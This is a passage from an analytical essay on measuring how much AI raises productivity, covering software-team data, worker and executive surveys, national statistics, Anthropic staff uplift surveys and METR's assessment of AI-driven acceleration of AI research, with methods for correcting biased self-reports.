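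These records measure output only by counting tasks, changes and releases, so they would not show whether a team that released equally often built something more useful each time. Teams also weren't assigned at random to use AI heavily, and the records come from before the agents of 2026. Review still seems to be a problem with newer tools. According to Pogorelec's *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (2026), a report from JetBrains, which makes programming software, describes pressure on reviewers and concern about reliability. Spotify more than doubled the number of changes it merges each month and then had to review its quality controls, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). It changed its testing and its ability to undo faulty releases, among other things.

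More changes also mean more repairs, even if the failure rate hardly rises. Suppose a team goes from 100 releases a month to 200 while the share that fail rises from 5% to 6%. Failures rise from 5 to 12. If each takes two days to repair, the team spends 24 days a month on repairs instead of 10, and the 14 extra days must be subtracted from the time AI saved.

Some of the extra work AI creates falls on people who didn't save any time. According to InfoQ, engineering leaders in Atlassian's 2026 survey reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output. A developer who submits a large change after an hour's work can correctly report a big saving, even if a senior colleague then spends an afternoon correcting it.

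Coordination can also hide a gain for a while. Suppose a feature needs five weeks of programming and four weeks of legal review, done in parallel. If AI cuts the programming to two and a half weeks, the company can launch after four weeks instead of five. Doubling the programmers' speed has made the launch only 1.25x as fast. The programmers can start something else in the meantime, but the company gets the rest of the benefit only if that project is worth doing.

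### DORA's surveys of software teams

DORA, a Google research programme, surveys software organisations to track throughput (how many changes teams release and how quickly) and stability, which falls when releases fail and need repair more often. In its 2024 data, according to Dubach, each 25-point rise in AI adoption went with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% lower stability.

The next survey, *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025), drew on answers from nearly 5,000 technology professionals and more than 100 hours of qualitative data. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) reports that 90% of respondents used AI at work, and that users spent a median of two hours a day with it. The links between AI adoption and both throughput and time spent on valuable work had turned positive, but adoption was still associated with more instability.

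The change is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much of the increase AI caused. DORA relies on what respondents report about their teams, and teams that release quickly may also be quicker to adopt AI. It also doesn't measure whether the extra releases earned any money. Faros AI found flat delivery where DORA found higher throughput, possibly because it used logs instead of survey answers or because it studied different teams.

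DORA has no newer survey data. Circei, who runs a company that sells engineering metrics, reports in *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (2026) that DORA announced in September 2026 that it would not run a survey this year. DORA's latest publication, *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), is a planning guide with a calculator. It describes the results as a "high-uncertainty estimate", as quoted by InfoQ (2026).

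*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026) attributes two figures to that guide, a 242% rise in incidents per pull request and a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents. If both described the same teams, those teams would be merging less than half as many pull requests as before, but the post describes teams that get more done. The figures probably come from different samples or averages, and neither should be used to estimate what a typical team loses to rework.

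### Danish workers' pay and hours

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) compares what Danish workers say about AI with official records. Working with the national statistics office, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed people in 11 occupations that AI chatbots are likely to affect, including software developers, accountants, teachers and office clerks. They invited 115,000 people in late 2024 and received about 25,000 usable answers from 7,000 workplaces. They then linked each answer to the respondent's monthly earnings and hours, and compared how these changed for chatbot users and non-users after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

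By December 2024, the average effects of chatbots on earnings and recorded hours were close to zero, and the confidence intervals ruled out anything above 2%. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect among people who used chatbots daily or reported large productivity gains. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use didn't hire or lay off people at a different rate from other workplaces.

The workers may still have gained, because the study measures pay and hours and would miss an employee who produced more in the same hours for the same salary. The researchers couldn't check output directly because their data on firms' finances ended in 2022. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), put the average time saving at 3%. If a third of that reached workers as pay, earnings would rise by 1%, which the 2026 estimates can't rule out. The lack of an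 effect among people who report large gains is harder to explain this way. Either these workers had overestimated their gains, or their employers hadn't raised their pay after two years.

The survey also asked people how they used the time they saved. Among users, 85% spent some of it on other work tasks, about 30% spent more time on the same tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. People may be reluctant to admit to breaks and leisure, but the answers suggest that these explain only a small part of the missing gain. The other tasks are a likelier explanation, since a saved hour adds little to a firm's output if it goes into work the firm could have done without.

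Chatbots created some of those other tasks. Even at workplaces with no policy of promoting AI, 12% of users said that chatbots had given them new work. Across the survey, 4% of non-users said the same. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% had more work because of AI, mostly from watching for and responding to students' use of it. Surveys that ask users how much time they save would leave those teachers out.

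### From an assisted hour to the whole workforce

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming ask a representative sample of Americans aged 18 to 64 about time saved with generative AI. People who used it for their job in the previous week say how many more hours they would have needed to do the same amount of work without it. Everyone else counts as saving no time.

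According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, 39.2% of workers in the second quarter of 2026 had used AI for work in the previous week. Workers used AI in 6.3% of all working hours and saved time equal to 2.2% of all working hours. If AI users work about as many hours as other people, these figures are enough to calculate the gain per AI-assisted hour, per user and across the workforce.

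| Base | Hours with AI | Hours saved, relative to hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| An hour of work with AI | 100% | 35% |
| An AI user's whole week | 16% | 6% |
| All workers' hours | 6.3% | 2.2% |

The same answers therefore support 1.35x, 1.06x and 1.02x, even with no error of judgement and no gain lost in a queue. Earlier results show the same pattern. Slashdot's *US Workers See AI-Induced Productivity Growth, Fed Survey Shows* reported that workers were 33% more productive in each hour they used AI. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reported that users saved 5.4% of their hours, and calculated a productivity gain of 1.1% for the whole workforce.

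The survey measures workers' estimates of the time they saved, which will be wrong if they misjudge how long the work would have taken without AI. It also covers the work people did with AI, so it measures uplift on new tasks, which can exceed the uplift in value. It doesn't show whether employers turned the saved time into output.

The survey could also miss very large gains, because its top answer is "more than 4 additional hours". A programmer who did three times as much in a 40-hour week would have needed 80 more hours without AI, but would tick the same box as someone who needed five. If one worker in a hundred had such a gain, their savings would equal 2% of all hours worked, nearly as much as the national estimate. Counting each of them as saving five hours would reduce that to about 0.1%. The survey is therefore weak evidence about whether a small group has gained 3x or more, although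 it is good evidence about ordinary workers.

This matters most for programmers. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* reports that workers in computer and mathematical occupations saved 2.6% of hours in the last quarter of 2024 and 3.5% in the third quarter of 2025, far below the median speed gain of 3x in METR's survey. The dates and samples differ, and many people in these occupations don't spend their days with coding agents, but the cap on answers could also explain part of the gap.

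### What executives report

Executives can compare their whole firm's sales with its headcount, but most see little effect from AI so far. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The business site People Matters reports that 89% saw no effect of AI on labour productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% saw none on employment.

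Employees are more positive than executives. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* describes a February 2026 Gallup poll of 23,717 US employees, in which 65% felt positive about AI's effect on productivity. These answers don't contradict the executives', because a person can be pleased with a saving too small to show up in a firm's accounts.

An executive's answer is also a self-report, from someone further from the work. It concerns output per worker instead of time, but nobody knows what the firm would have sold without AI. If AI raised productivity by 1% in a year when sales grew by 6%, an executive could easily attribute all the growth to demand or prices. An answer of "no impact" is therefore strong evidence against a doubling of the firm's output but only weak evidence against a gain of 1% or 2%.

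*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze et al., 2026) reports more favourable results from a second survey, of nearly 750 US executives, most of them chief financial officers according to RIETI, a Japanese research institute. More than half of the firms had invested in AI. Executives reported gains in labour productivity, which were largest in finance and high-skill services, and expected them to grow in 2026.

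The two surveys conflict less than they appear to. If 89% of firms gained nothing and the rest gained 10%, the average gain would still be 1.1%. The firms and questions also differed. Baslandze and colleagues link the gains mainly to innovation and demand, and they measure productivity through revenue. A firm that used AI to design a product it could sell at a higher price would therefore count as more productive even if nobody worked faster. Surveys of hours saved would miss that gain, so they could understate how much a company benefits from AI.

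### National productivity statistics

National statistics measure output per hour worked, whatever caused it to change. US productivity outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, and manufacturing productivity at only 0.3%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). One strong quarter is weak evidence of AI's effect. Growth over the full year to that quarter was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, so the annual rate over the previous three quarters was about 1.6%.

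That annual figure is close to the average for the current business cycle, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics put at 2.2% in March 2026. It shows no sign of a sudden acceleration, but growth might have been slower without AI.

AI's expected effect on growth is small. In the US worker survey, the share of hours saved rose from 1.6% in the first quarter of 2025 to 2.2% a year later. If employers had turned all the additional time saved into output, AI would have added about half a percentage point to that year's growth. Ordinary revisions can be a large fraction of an effect that size. The Bureau's March figure for the business cycle was 0.2 points higher than its previous one, largely because it had lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025.

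Comparing productivity growth across industries might help to separate AI from other causes. Fortune (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City traced most of the recent pickup to a few industries and called it "not yet broad-based". That pattern would fit an AI effect if those industries had adopted AI more intensively than the rest, but something else that happened in them could equally explain it.

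Forecasts for the economy vary almost as much as individual workers' reports. Humlum and Vestergaard cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's prediction that AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital don't explain. ITPro reports other estimates of 1.5 points over a decade, or about 0.15 a year. Tamkin and McCrory used Claude chats to calculate a gain of 1.8% a year in labour productivity. That is a different measure, but this can't explain most of the 25-fold gap with Acemoglu's figure. The forecasts differ mainly in their assumptions about how much work AI will speed up, and by how much.

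### Whether the gains are only late

Economists who expect more from AI reply that firms have to reorganise before a new technology pays off. Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the gains from computers did not appear in those statistics until the late 1990s. Reorganising takes working time but produces nothing to sell at first. If AI saves a firm's staff 6% of their time and they spend 8% on training and new procedures, output per hour falls by roughly 2%. Once the reorganisation ends, the full gain appears. Economists call this pattern a J-curve because a graph of productivity dips before it rises.

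The Danish answers show that firms are doing this kind of work. About 26% of the new AI-related tasks involved fitting chatbots into the workplace, for instance by writing usage policies, and that work should shrink with time. Another 35% involved checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, which may last as long as people use tools that make mistakes. Only the first kind of work gives reason to expect a later rise, unless the tools also become reliable enough to need less checking.

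If the delay comes from reorganisation, firms that started early should be the first to benefit. At Danish workplaces where employers had encouraged chatbot use, bought a company chatbot and trained their staff, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. Yet by the end of 2024, employment and total wages at these workplaces had changed no differently from those elsewhere. Humlum and Vestergaard consider their results consistent with the bottom of a J-curve. Two years may have been too short, and without data on output, the researchers couldn't see whether these firms had begun to outperform others.

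Some newer evidence is consistent with a delay. The link between AI and throughput in DORA's surveys went from negative to positive within a year, and American workers report saving more time than they did in 2024. But better tools could have caused both changes without any reorganisation. DORA's guide predicts a J-curve for most organisations but calls its depth and length unpredictable, so a firm with flat results can't use the guide to decide whether to wait or give up.

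History also suggests that the gains could take a long time to appear. Fortune reports the argument that technologies usually take 20 to 30 years to spread across regions, occupations and firms, and that a lag of three to five years for AI would be a huge change from the past. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted, on average, that AI would raise productivity at their firms by a modest 1.4% over the next three years, with 0.8% more output and 0.7% fewer staff.

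## What staff at AI laboratories report

AI laboratories employ some of the earliest and heaviest users of coding agents, so large gains should appear there first. Forecasters of AI progress pay close attention to what laboratory staff report because if AI speeds up the people who build AI, better models arrive sooner and may speed up the work again. The fullest public record comes from Anthropic, where the reported gain rose from 1.5x in August 2025 to about 4x in March 2026.

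### A 50% gain in 2025

The first of these figures comes from Anthropic's (2025) survey of 132 engineers and researchers. Of these, 68 answered a notice in the company's chat channels. The other 64 were among 207 people on 20 teams whom the survey's organizers messaged directly.

Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asks "How does Claude currently affect your productivity?" and offers eight answers: "I get less done than before", no significant change, five bands of 20 percentage points from 0–20% to 80–100% more done in the same time, and more than 100% more. The answers averaged a 50% gain, and 14% of respondents chose the top answer. Their recalled gains from about a year earlier averaged 20%.

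The top answer is open-ended, so it doesn't show how large the biggest gains were, as in the American survey of hours saved. For example, if the average was based on a gain of 110% for each of the 14% who chose it, but they had gained 200%, the overall figure should have been about 63%.

The question also leaves unclear which work to count. Respondents used Claude in 59% of their work and estimated that 27% of this assisted work wouldn't have been done otherwise, or about 16% of all their work. This extra work probably had some value, since it included documentation, tests and cleanup of badly structured code. If it had none, and if the shares refer to output, a gain of 1.5x would shrink to about 1.26x.

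The survey's first question asks for the respondent's name, and Anthropic acknowledges that employees may have exaggerated the benefits of their own company's product. Anthropic also compares the survey result with the number of pull requests merged per engineer per day, which rose by 67% when its engineers adopted Claude Code. That increase roughly fits a 50% gain, but it would also fit a smaller one, because pull requests can increase faster than finished work.

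Anthropic was aware that developers in METR's 2025 trial had misjudged their speed. It points out that its own staff avoided giving Claude the kinds of tasks that METR had linked to the slowdown, such as those that depend on unwritten knowledge. Choosing tasks well could produce a real gain, but people could still misjudge its size.

### Surveys published with new models

With each new model, Anthropic publishes a system card describing the model's abilities and risks. Some cards include small staff surveys. These cover productivity, but they mainly help the company decide whether a model can do enough AI research to require stricter safeguards.

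An early survey of only power users found a median productivity gain of 2x and a mean of more than 3x, according to a thread that wunan quotes on the forum LessWrong. The figures apparently come from the card for Claude Opus 4.5. The much higher mean suggests that a few people reported very large gains. The thread's writer suspected that the numbers were inflated.

For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 technical staff and deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure roles. The median reported productivity gain was again 2x, but the mean was about 2.5x. Adding ordinary users may therefore have lowered the mean mainly by diluting the highest answers, although the model had changed too. The card doesn't give the wording of the productivity question, so it is unclear whether respondents compared Opus 4.6 with no AI or with an earlier model.

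The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who thought it likely or already possible, several of whom had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one, such as a very low estimate of their own gain from the model. Anthropic reports that all five either had a different or easier standard in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. It gives the final result as none out of 16.

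### What METR found wrong with the 16-person survey

Anthropic relied heavily on that survey result when it argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agrees that the risk was very low, partly because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of such automation. But METR didn't think the survey could establish that the risk was low.

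One serious problem was that the most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Fifteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as fifteen who put it at 1%. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

The survey's framing could also have lowered the answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, Anthropic's name for the stricter level of safeguards, and staff read in its opening that their answers were a main input for ruling that level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months, so an employee could easily infer which answer the company expected.

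The follow-up could only lower the count, because Anthropic questioned the five people whose answers implied higher risk but didn't ask the other eleven whether they had been thinking of too high a standard. METR saw no reason to suspect strong pressure in the follow-up conversations, though it had only summaries of them. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's risk report had counted this as a negative answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

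METR's other serious objection was that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work, as its own trial had shown. It especially doubted that staff who had spent little time with a model could predict what it might do with better tools. METR considered the framing, the follow-up and the small sample minor problems by comparison.

Most of these criticisms concern the replacement question. They don't show that the 2x median is too high. A questionnaire that draws attention to what a model can't do might lead people to report smaller gains, while the general optimism about AI seen in METR's trial would lead them to report larger ones.

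Anthropic's next survey covered 18 staff who used Claude Mythos Preview. One respondent thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of improvements to its supporting software. Anthropic did not discuss the answers with the respondents, but suspected that doing so would have lowered these numbers too.

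### Four times the output

The best-known figure comes from a larger poll in March 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company asked 130 employees from across its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI models. The median answer was around 4x. The question covered the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway, which should exclude most work that people do only because AI makes it quick.

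| Survey | Respondents | Form of the answer | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Eight options, the highest "more than 100%" | Mean 1.5x |
| Apparently Opus 4.5 | Power users | Not stated | Median 2x, mean over 3x |
| Opus 4.6, early 2026 | 16 technical staff in mixed roles | Not stated | Median 2x, mean 2.5x, range 1.3x to 8x |
| Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 staff across research teams | Not stated | Median about 4x |

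The rise from 1.5x to 4x probably reflects a real improvement in the tools, but the size of that improvement is uncertain because the respondents and the questions also changed. On the 2025 questionnaire, someone with a 4x gain could only have answered "more than 100%".

The careful wording of the March question makes the answer harder to believe. For people's usual projects to go four times as fast, AI would have to eliminate three quarters of the total time they used to take, including meetings, reviews and waiting for experiments. Some respondents may have considered only the part of their job that they do with Claude. Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat lower than reported, because many respondents may not have considered the subtleties of the question and because METR has found that developers can overestimate their gains. Anthropic still considers it plausible that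 many technical staff do their core work several times faster with AI than without it.

In the system card for Mythos Preview, published in April, Anthropic judged that AI's effect on its overall progress was "well short of" a sustained doubling. It said the acceleration was mainly in engineering, with less in research judgement. Large gains in individual productivity are compatible with this judgement, because progress depends on more than how quickly each employee works. Anthropic would expect to need far more than a doubling of individual productivity to double its rate of progress.

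### From faster researchers to faster research

AI researchers think of experiments, write the code for them and run them on large numbers of chips. If researchers become four times as fast but have no more computing power, they will soon have more experiments ready than they can run. Research therefore speeds up by less than four times.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates by how much in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He assumes that

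research speed = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in experiment compute)^0.45

so that doubling both inputs doubles the speed. If compute stays the same, an uplift of 4x makes research 4^0.55, or about 2.15 times, as fast.

Faster research also speeds up only the part of AI progress that comes from better methods. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of progress to better methods and one third to larger training runs, which happen because companies buy more chips. Overall progress is therefore 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75, times as fast. The table applies his formulas to other values.

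| Researcher uplift | Speed of research | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55x | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| 2x | 1.5x | 1.3x |
| 2.8x | 1.8x | 1.5x |
| 4x | 2.1x | 1.8x |
| 5.3x | 2.5x | 2x |

The exponents are rough guesses. Greenblatt considers it somewhat plausible that labour's exponent is as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7. At those values, a 4x uplift would speed up overall progress by 1.3x or 2.1x respectively. The higher figure would exceed the doubling that Anthropic treats as a dramatic acceleration.

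### Greenblatt's objection

In these formulas, a 4x uplift means that Anthropic would be indifferent between its current position and one in which all its technical staff had no AI but worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely. He guessed that the uplift was 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone, and believed that well-informed Anthropic employees who had thought about it in detail would put it closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

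Greenblatt also argued that Anthropic didn't seem to accept what its figure implied. If he believed the uplift was truly 4x, he would expect AI to be able to automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four. The Mythos card said that Anthropic took the figure seriously and that it matched the company's own experience of the model. But the card also claimed that the uplift would have to be about ten times larger, which would mean roughly 40x, for AI to double overall progress through staff productivity. Greenblatt's formulas put the requirement at about 5x, and a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts it at around 8x.

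Anthropic's claim would make more sense if its survey mostly captured general impressions. Staff might well report 40x by the time progress had actually doubled. But in that case a reported 4x can't be used in a formula as if it were a measurement.

Greenblatt wanted Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it. *When AI builds itself* later supplied part of this, giving the number of respondents and a paraphrase of the question. Greenblatt would also rather hear from employees who understand the different meanings of uplift than from a representative sample. That would reduce misunderstandings, though people who think a lot about AI forecasting may share other biases. His 1.55x estimate is also a personal judgement, and he expressed low confidence in it.

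### Kwa's estimate from lines of code

Kwa, the METR researcher, tried to estimate the same quantity without asking anyone how productive they felt. He started from Anthropic's statement that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each merged 8 times as much code per day as they had before coding agents. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI doesn't help at all with the other half, and that a line of code is worth as much now as before. He also assumes that people divide their time in the way that produces the most research. If research output is the product of code and everything else, each raised to the power of its share of the time, then

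researcher uplift = 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 ≈ 2.83

The formula assumes that people keep spending half their time on code. They may now spend more or less, depending on the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, but this makes little difference to the result.

| Elasticity of substitution | Implied speedup on coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
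| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

In the first row, code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers have moved most of their time away from coding. They can still produce 8 times as much code only if AI has made coding 23 times as fast. In the last row, extra code is a good substitute for other work, so they code nearly all day and a much smaller speedup is enough. The two effects almost cancel. If M is the increase in code, the elasticity changes the answer in proportion to

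−ln M + (ln M)²/2

at least when it is close to 1. This expression is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, and 8 happens to be very close to that. With a threefold increase in code, the choice of elasticity would matter more.

The share of time spent coding matters much more. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he notes that a fuller analysis should vary it. The same formula gives an uplift of 1.9x if the share is 30%, which is close to the estimates for ordinary software companies, and 4.3x if it is 70%, which would support the staff's own answers.

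A line of code may also be worth less than it used to be. Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x when he assumes that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. AI may also make code wordier, and his rough central estimate from METR's 2025 trial is that it makes code 1.83 times as long. Adjusting for that as well leaves a true increase in code of about 4.4x and an uplift of roughly 1.8x to 2.1x.

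Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the increase. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI was probably already writing most of it. It rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level over the next two quarters, although in his experience the newer models aren't much wordier. But people with very fast tools may stop reading what they merge, so nobody notices code that should be shorter. They may also write code of little use because it is easy or fun, which would contradict his assumption that they divide their time well.

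If AI also made everything besides coding 1.3 times as fast, the estimated uplift would rise from 2.83x to 3.2x. Taking all this into account, Kwa thinks coding agents alone probably more than double a researcher's output at Anthropic, and he gives 2.5x as a reasonable central estimate. Some of his METR colleagues disagree.

With Greenblatt's exponent, an uplift of 2.83x makes research 1.77 times as fast. This leaves out the third of AI progress that comes from larger training runs. Including it, overall progress is about 1.5 times as fast. Kwa thinks a researcher uplift of 3.5x would bring Anthropic to its doubling threshold, while Greenblatt's figure is 5.3x, because Kwa applies the threshold to research speed and Greenblatt applies it to AI progress as a whole.

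### METR's assessment of November 2026

The arguments about 4x and 8x are both attempts to infer company-wide effects from effects on individual staff. METR later started at the company level, measuring how quickly Anthropic's models were improving and then judging how much of the acceleration was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on this for eleven weeks between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

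The main measurement uses an index that Anthropic built from the results of hundreds of benchmarks. A statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's capability on one scale, so researchers can compare models that haven't been tested on all the same benchmarks. They then plot the best models' scores against time, fit one straight line to the earlier period and another to the later one, and divide the second slope by the first. A ratio of 2 means that the score is rising twice as fast, not that the models are becoming twice as useful.

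METR estimates that Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

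The estimated acceleration depends considerably on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so anyone relying on public releases would see less acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

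METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it is very uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Other non-AI factors probably mattered more in late 2025 than later.

Readers can't check how METR arrived at 80%. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it lists the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the matter.

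Anthropic's own public estimate was only slightly lower. In an August report, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had in mid-July may already have crossed its early warning threshold.

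It is unclear whether the company benefits from reporting rapid progress. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and evidence of rapid progress could attract investors. But its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down, and a faster measured pace brought the company closer to its own safety threshold.

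### How well the assessment fits the staff's estimates

If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1x to 1.9x, it alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7x. Under Greenblatt's formulas, that pace would require a researcher uplift of about 3.8x, close to the 4x that staff reported in March.

This agreement is weak evidence for the exact figure, because a wide range of uplifts would fit almost as well. Using the ends of METR's interval instead of 1.9 gives researcher uplifts of about 2.3x and 8x. The estimate for all developers, 1.4, gives about 2x. Changing labour's exponent from 0.55 to 0.7 lowers the central uplift to about 2.9x, and changing it to 0.3 raises it above 11x. Kwa's 2.5x therefore also fits METR's result.

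Greenblatt's 1.55x fits less well. It implies overall progress of about 1.2x, within the 1.15x to 1.3x speedup he expected for 2026, according to Mowshowitz. His guess may still have been right for Mythos Preview in the spring, since Anthropic's staff had newer models by October. But METR's result is evidence against the view that AI had barely sped up work at Anthropic by then.

The starting points also differ. Respondents to the March poll were asked for a comparison with no AI, while METR compared recent progress with a period when staff already had some help from AI. In the 2025 survey, staff put that help at 20% for mid-2024 and 50% for August 2025. If even part of this was real, the total uplift since before AI would be larger than the calculation suggests.

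A laboratory can also progress faster without its staff working faster. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, humans chose an open problem in AI safety and decided how to score the results. Agents then spent 800 hours in total on the problem and designed every experiment themselves. Such agents could speed up a laboratory even if most employees overestimated how much AI helped their own projects. A few highly productive teams could have the same effect, and the typical employee's gain could then be far below 4x.

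The index mostly covers tasks with clear answers, so it may also miss slower progress on judgement and other hard-to-test abilities. METR's attribution of the acceleration to AI isn't fully independent of what employees believe. Lorica lists staff surveys and interviews among the evidence METR reviewed, so if people at Anthropic generally overestimate how much AI helps them, that error could have affected the 80% figure.

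## How forecasters should combine the reports

A forecaster who wants to know how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers can start from the 4x those researchers reported, Kwa's 2.5x or Greenblatt's 1.55x. The three figures are poorly suited to averaging because they come from different methods and dates and don't all measure the same thing. Medical statisticians have similar trouble when they pool treatment studies that differ in quality, dose and patients.

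Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues developed a method for such cases in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (2009). They first write down the exact question they want to answer. For each study, they then imagine a flawless version that measures what the study was meant to measure. Comparing the real study with the flawless version shows how rigorous the study is, and comparing the flawless version with their own question shows how relevant it is.

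Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the value of what Anthropic's researchers produced in December 2026, using METR's survey of 349 technical workers. If respondents misjudged how long their work would have taken without AI, that is a problem of rigour. Even with perfect answers, the survey would have problems of relevance, because the respondents mostly had other kinds of jobs, their tools were about nine months older, and the 3x median measures speed rather than value.

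The same approach gives a procedure for AI uplift.

| Step | What the forecaster does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the quantity | Names the people, the date, the comparison, and speed or value | Value of a team's output in December 2026, against no AI |
| Sort the reports | Groups them by date, tool, task and question | Keeps Anthropic's 1.5x from August 2025 apart from its 4x from March 2026 |
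| Convert the units | Turns every figure into a multiplier for the whole job | 2.1x for 1.3 hours of an eight-hour day becomes 1.2x |
| Correct for bias | Divides by the likely overestimate | 3x / 1.5 = 2x |
| Widen the range | Adds doubt about the correction to the random error | 2x becomes 1.1x to 3.6x |
| Combine | Weights the result against trials and output data | 2x from a survey and 1.4x from a trial become 1.6x |

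People are most likely to skip widening the interval. Turner and colleagues point out that shifting the estimate would be enough if the size of the bias were known, but it usually isn't, so the interval has to widen too. They tried their method on eight studies of an injection for pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood, only one of which was randomized. The adjustment made the estimated benefit about 10% larger, so correcting for bias doesn't always lower an estimate. It also nearly tripled the estimate's variance, which makes the interval about 1.7 times as wide.

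### What a larger survey can't fix

In spring 2021, a survey of Facebook users on COVID-19 vaccination received about 250,000 responses a week. *Unrepresentative big surveys* (Bradley, 2021) reports that by May the survey overestimated the share of American adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points, far more than its stated uncertainty. Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021) reports that, allowing for this bias, the survey was only as informative as a proper sample of fewer than ten people. A poll of 1,000 people designed to represent the population came close to the official count.

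The same thing happens with uplift. On a logarithmic scale, each report is the true uplift plus a bias that everyone shares and an individual error, which here also includes real differences in how much AI helps people. If a forecaster averages n reports and subtracts a best guess of the bias, the typical error that remains is

√(bias variance + individual variance / n)

Adding respondents reduces only the individual part. The bias variance measures the forecaster's uncertainty about the shared bias, so another thousand answers with the same bias don't reduce that variance.

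### A worked example

The following calculation is an illustration. It starts from METR's median report of 3x speed from 349 people, but the other inputs are assumptions. Suppose the best guess is that people overestimate by a factor of 1.5, as in METR's 2025 trial. Let the standard deviation, in natural logarithms, be 0.35 for this bias and 0.6 for individual answers. The second figure means that about two thirds of people answer within a factor of 1.8 of the median.

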